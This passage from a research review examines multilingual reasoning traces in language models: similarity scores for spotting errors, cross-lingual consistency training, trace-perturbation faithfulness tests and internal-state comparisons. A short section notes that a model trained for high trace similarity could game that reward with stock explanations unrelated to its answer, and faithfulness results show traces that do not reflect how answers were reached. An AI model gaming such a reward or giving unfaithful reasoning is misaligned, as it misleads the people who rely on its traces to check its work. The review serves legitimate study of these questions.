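The matching probably overcorrects for difficulty, and Sun and colleagues describe the adjusted figure as a lower bound. Among questions that exactly two languages get right, two of the other five languages succeed when English and Chinese are both wrong, but none do when both are right. Judged by those five languages, the correct pairs therefore come from harder questions than the wrong pairs they are meant to match. Matching on how many of the other five languages succeed would be fairer. The data are compatible with either no link between S and correctness beyond difficulty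 or a modest one.

The sample also leaves out errors like the one about the Foreign and Commonwealth Office. The filter keeps only questions that a model answers correctly in at least two languages, so a mistake it makes in all seven can't be among the 225. Such mistakes may well have very similar traces, as this one did, and the contrast across all shared errors would then be smaller than 0.293.

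### Deciding which traces to review

Even a signal that mostly reflects difficulty can help reviewers decide what to check. Suppose a reviewer can check only a quarter of the pairs with matching answers and picks those with the lowest S within each model, benchmark and language pair. Sun and colleagues calculate that this quarter contains 44.0% of the 225 errors. Ranking by H would find 28.9% of them, and choosing at random would find 25%.

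The reviewer reads about 2,850 pairs and finds 99 errors, compared with the 56 expected by chance. More than 96% of the reviewed pairs are correct, and the unreviewed pairs contain another 126 errors. S can therefore help set the order of review when time is short, but a low score is weak evidence of an error, and an important answer is still worth checking when its score is high.

If answers in all seven languages are available, comparing them all is simpler and works better on this sample. It would reveal a disagreement for each of these 225 errors, because at least two of the other languages gave the right answer every time. Sun and colleagues' claim that no comparison of answers can find these errors is true only for comparisons between the two languages in the pair. We estimate that comparing all seven would also flag about 1,700 correct pairs, the roughly 15% where some other language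 failed, so a reviewer would find every error by reading about 1,900 pairs, a sixth of the total.

This result depends on the same filter, because an error shared by all seven languages would pass the answer check. If the traces with that error were as similar as those about the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the error would probably also pass a check based on S. S is therefore most useful when a reviewer has traces in only two languages.

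### Is divergence a fault?

Some methods, such as self-consistency (2022), work only because traces differ. Self-consistency has the model write several traces for the same question at a temperature above 0, then takes the most frequent final answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a yes/no question right. If five traces make their mistakes independently, the majority answer is right 68% of the time. If the traces always agree, accuracy stays at 60%.

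In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct. They used it to pick the best of eight solutions, either all in one language or spread across eight languages. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 81.3% when choosing within one language and 92.4% when choosing across languages. All six models they tested improved, by between 7 and 13 points.

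The 81.3% is an average over eight languages, some of which the model handles much less well than English. Those languages benefit from any pool that includes an English solution, which explains part of this gain. The mixed pool beat sampling in English alone only when there were few samples, and the advantage faded as the number grew. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that a large set of English samples already covers a wide range of reasoning paths. This fits the evidence that much of the variety between languages also appears within one language.

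They didn't examine how the reasoning differed between languages, so we can't be sure the gain comes from different methods. Eight traces could use the same method but contain errors in different places, and a reward model would still do better with eight to choose from.

Sun and colleagues argue that multilingual systems should also be judged on whether people who read the trace get comparable supporting evidence for the same conclusion in every language. They call this evidentiary consistency. For example, a model can be equally accurate in English and Hindi but give Hindi users worse explanations.

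These two views conflict less than they seem to, because a reward model compares all the traces while a person normally reads only one. A developer could sample varied solutions in several languages, pick the best one, and then write it up equally well in each user's language.

"Comparable" is harder to define. Requiring identical explanations would be unreasonable, since two English traces for differently worded versions of a question had an average S of only about 0.63. A better standard is that nobody should miss something they need because of the language they asked in. In the sandals example, the English trace includes the point that thick socks don't help much, but the Spanish trace doesn't mention socks, so a Spanish speaker who planned to wear them wouldn't find this out. Merging two steps into one can lower S by as much as leaving out a point like this, so someone still has to read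 the traces and judge whether the difference matters.

### Training a model to agree

If agreement between languages is desirable, developers could train for it directly. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, did this for final answers. They took 1,000 English math questions, had the model translate them into other languages, and sampled 32 answers per question in each language. Each answer y then earned a reward based on how common it was across all the languages:

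$$R=\log q(y)$$

Here q(y) is the share of all sampled answers that equal y. Suppose 70% of the answers to the bagel problem are 8 and 30% are 20. An answer of 8 gets a reward of log 0.7 = −0.36 and an answer of 20 gets log 0.3 = −1.20, so training pushes the model towards answering 8 in every language. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if the shares were reversed, training would push the model towards 20 instead.

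The most common answer was right often enough for the method to work well. Average accuracy on MGSM rose by 7.8 points for the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models and by 21.7 points for the largest. Agreement between languages also rose, as intended. A few results got worse, such as the 7B model's accuracy in Swahili, which fell from 19.8% to 17.6%.

Training of this kind makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in each of two languages, makes its mistakes independently, and has four equally likely wrong answers to choose from. Both answers are right 64% of the time, and they are the same wrong answer 1% of the time. When the answers match, they are right 64 times out of 65, or about 98.5% of the time. Now suppose training makes the model repeat its first-language answer in the second language. Agreement rises from 65% to 100%,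 but accuracy stays at 80%, so matching answers are no more likely to be right than a single answer.

This is an extreme case, and Elhady and colleagues found real gains in accuracy. But one of their results suggests something similar. Taking a majority vote over 32 samples, rather than using one, raised the smallest model's average accuracy by 4.7 points before training and by 2.8 points after. Voting helps less when the samples are more alike, but it also has fewer errors to correct when the model is more accurate.

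Their reward ignored the reasoning text. A model could more easily earn a reward for high S without improving, because it could write the same stock explanation in every language even if the explanation had nothing to do with the answer. For this reason, Sun and colleagues advise against using their scores as a training target. Anyone using S as evidence about a model would also need to know whether the developer had trained for something like it.

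### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

Altering a trace is a better way to find out whether the model uses it than comparing it with another trace. Zhao and colleagues had models answer MGSM problems from damaged versions of their own traces. In one test they removed the first, middle or last third of the trace, and in another they changed a number in its last sentence. For example, if a trace for the bagel problem ended with "23 − 15 = 8", they would change the 8 to a 9. If the model then answers 9, it has evidently taken its answer from the trace.

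The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter version of R1 that is based on Qwen.

| Language | Accuracy lost without the last third | Accuracy lost after the inserted error | Answers that match the inserted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 points | 16 points | 12% |
| German | 30 points | 57 points | 43% |
| French | 21 points | 60 points | 46% |
| Japanese | 30 points | 62 points | 57% |
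| Chinese | 14 points | 64 points | 59% |
| Swahili | 20 points | 33 points | 60% |

This model copied the wrong number about five times as often in Chinese as in English. English and Chinese traces could therefore match sentence for sentence but affect the answer to very different degrees.

English doesn't have the lowest matching rate in every model, although Zhao and colleagues say its rates are consistently lower than those of other languages. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate was 56% in English, 57% in German and 46% in French. In the largest Llama-based version, Chinese had the lowest rate, at 7%.

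An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. If the trace ends with "23 − 15 = 9" and the model answers 8, the model may not have used the trace, which would suggest that the trace is unfaithful. Or it may have used the trace and corrected the subtraction, which would suggest that the trace is useful.

The two tests can even support opposite conclusions. Qwen3-32B lost 76 points of accuracy without the last third of its English traces, which suggests that it relies on them heavily, but it lost only 22 points with the inserted error. The model may have recovered the right number from the earlier steps. This seems at least as likely as Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the Qwen3 models may have seen the problems during training and remembered the answers, because a remembered answer should also have survived the loss of the last third.

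#### The same trace with a different question

In the swapping experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that both the trace and the language of the question affect accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-based version of R1 fell to 40% accuracy on Chinese questions when it had to use Telugu traces, and rose to 87% on Telugu questions when it had to use Chinese traces.

The model answered 26% of the Swahili questions correctly with its own Swahili traces. It answered 33% correctly with the same traces when the questions were in English, presumably because it understood the English questions better and could make up for some of what the traces lacked.

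Accuracy was usually higher with Swahili or Telugu traces translated into English than with the originals. A trace and its translation would have a very high S, but the model made better use of the English version. (Some of the gain may come from the translator tidying up the text.)

#### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model may have its answer before it writes most of the trace. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports a test of this in 11 languages, again with Qwen-based versions of R1. The researchers cut off each trace at a series of points, from beginning to end, and had the model answer immediately. With no reasoning text, accuracy on MGSM was already around 20% in several widely used languages.

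Another score gives credit for correct answers that come before the trace states the answer. The largest model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili, and the smallest scored 0.38 and 0.08. The models may therefore depend more on the written trace in Swahili than in English, even when the two traces make the same points. On competition problems, scores were close to zero in every language, so the models seem to need the written steps when the problem is hard.

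Some of the early answers came from memory. The researchers changed one number in each question so that the old answer should no longer be right. With no reasoning trace, the largest model still gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts on 27% to 47% of the questions, depending on the language. These figures are slightly too high because about one edit in ten left the answer unchanged.

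### Comparing what happens inside the model

The experiments so far look only at the model's inputs and outputs. With open models, researchers can also compare the internal states. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* uses the logit lens, which reads the hidden state at each layer as if it were the model's final output. The researchers recorded the rank of the correct answer's first token at each layer. Within each model, this rank changed similarly across layers in all 11 languages, although accuracy differed a great deal between languages. The researchers conclude that the internal mechanism is largely independent of language.

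This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the rank of one token is a coarse measure and two different calculations that end in the same number could produce similar curves. The finding does show that the answer emerges at about the same depth in each language, which we couldn't have learned from the traces.

Hidden states are closer to the English ones in high-resource languages, and this closeness depends little on whether the answer is right. The cosine between German and English hidden states was almost as high for wrong German answers as for right ones, and the cosine for Swahili was lower in both cases. But in Thai, similarity to English was higher when the answer was right. Internal similarity to English is therefore no more reliable as a sign of correctness than similar text is. It also needs to be compared with the similarity between unrelated problems, for the same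 reason that raw sentence cosines do. The study covers only mathematics and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

A smaller experiment shows that the result can depend on which internal quantity we measure. In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a small Qwen model matching Chinese and English descriptions of causal chains, such as a toaster that heats, bread that toasts and an aroma that spreads. They measured attention, which determines how strongly the model draws on each earlier word. Attention was stronger on subjects in Chinese and on verbs in English. But when the model reasoned correctly, its hidden states were similar in the two languages.

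#### Similar features that can't be exchanged

If two internal states are similar, we might expect that replacing part of one with the matching part of the other would not change what the model does. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They gave five small models the MGSM problems in six languages and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six.

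They then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a hidden state as a combination of features, with at most 128 active at a time. If the same feature is active in the English and the Russian trace for a problem, the two languages share it. At each layer they trained one ordinary autoencoder and one that was also trained to describe the same problem with similar features in every language. The second kind should make the languages look more alike, but it changes only how the hidden states are described, not the model itself.

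To test whether shared features play the same role, the researchers took the features active in both languages, replaced their values in one trace with those from the other, and ran the rest of the model. They measured how much the next-token probabilities changed and divided this by the number of features replaced. A small change per feature means the features are nearly interchangeable.

| Model | Problems solved in all six languages | Features shared (ordinary autoencoder) | Average gain in geometric similarity | Layers where features became more interchangeable |
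|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

The added incentive raised geometric similarity at nearly every layer, but the features became more interchangeable at only 39 of the 78 layers. Llama had the largest gain in similarity, but its features became more interchangeable at fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, similarity rose while the features became less interchangeable at every layer.

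All the models solved their problems correctly in all six languages, but the proportion of features those languages shared (third column) ranged from about 5% in Llama to about 90% in Gemma. Correct answers in several languages are evidently weak evidence of how much of the internal description those languages share.

Gemma's high figure is less impressive than it looks. In the layer where Bogdanov and Huang ran this check, swapping values with a different problem disturbed the model no more than swapping them with the same problem in another language. They attribute this to Gemma sharing about 90% of its features regardless of the problem. Text scores have the same weakness when unrelated sentences have a high cosine similarity.

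Llama's low figure also calls for caution, because an autoencoder might learn separate English and Russian features for the same idea, which would make the model's processing of the two languages look more different than it is. The most consistently shared features mostly mark the move from reasoning to answer, such as the verb that introduces the answer, so we learn less from them about the mathematics in the middle. The study also sampled only one trace per problem in each language, so it can't show how much swapping features between two English traces would disturb the model.

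This evidence suggests that visible agreement across languages can occur without internal agreement, and vice versa. A model can reach the same correct answers in six languages with few internal features in common, and it can rely on a Chinese trace far more than on an English one. Conversely, German hidden states stay close to English ones even when the German answer is wrong. The evidence is indirect because these studies compared answers or internal states without scoring how similar the traces were as text. Sun and colleagues measured the text but nothing internal, partly because two of their six models are closed. With an open model, researchers could compute both S and hidden-state similarity for the same pairs of traces, using unrelated problems as a baseline for each, and check whether the two are correlated.
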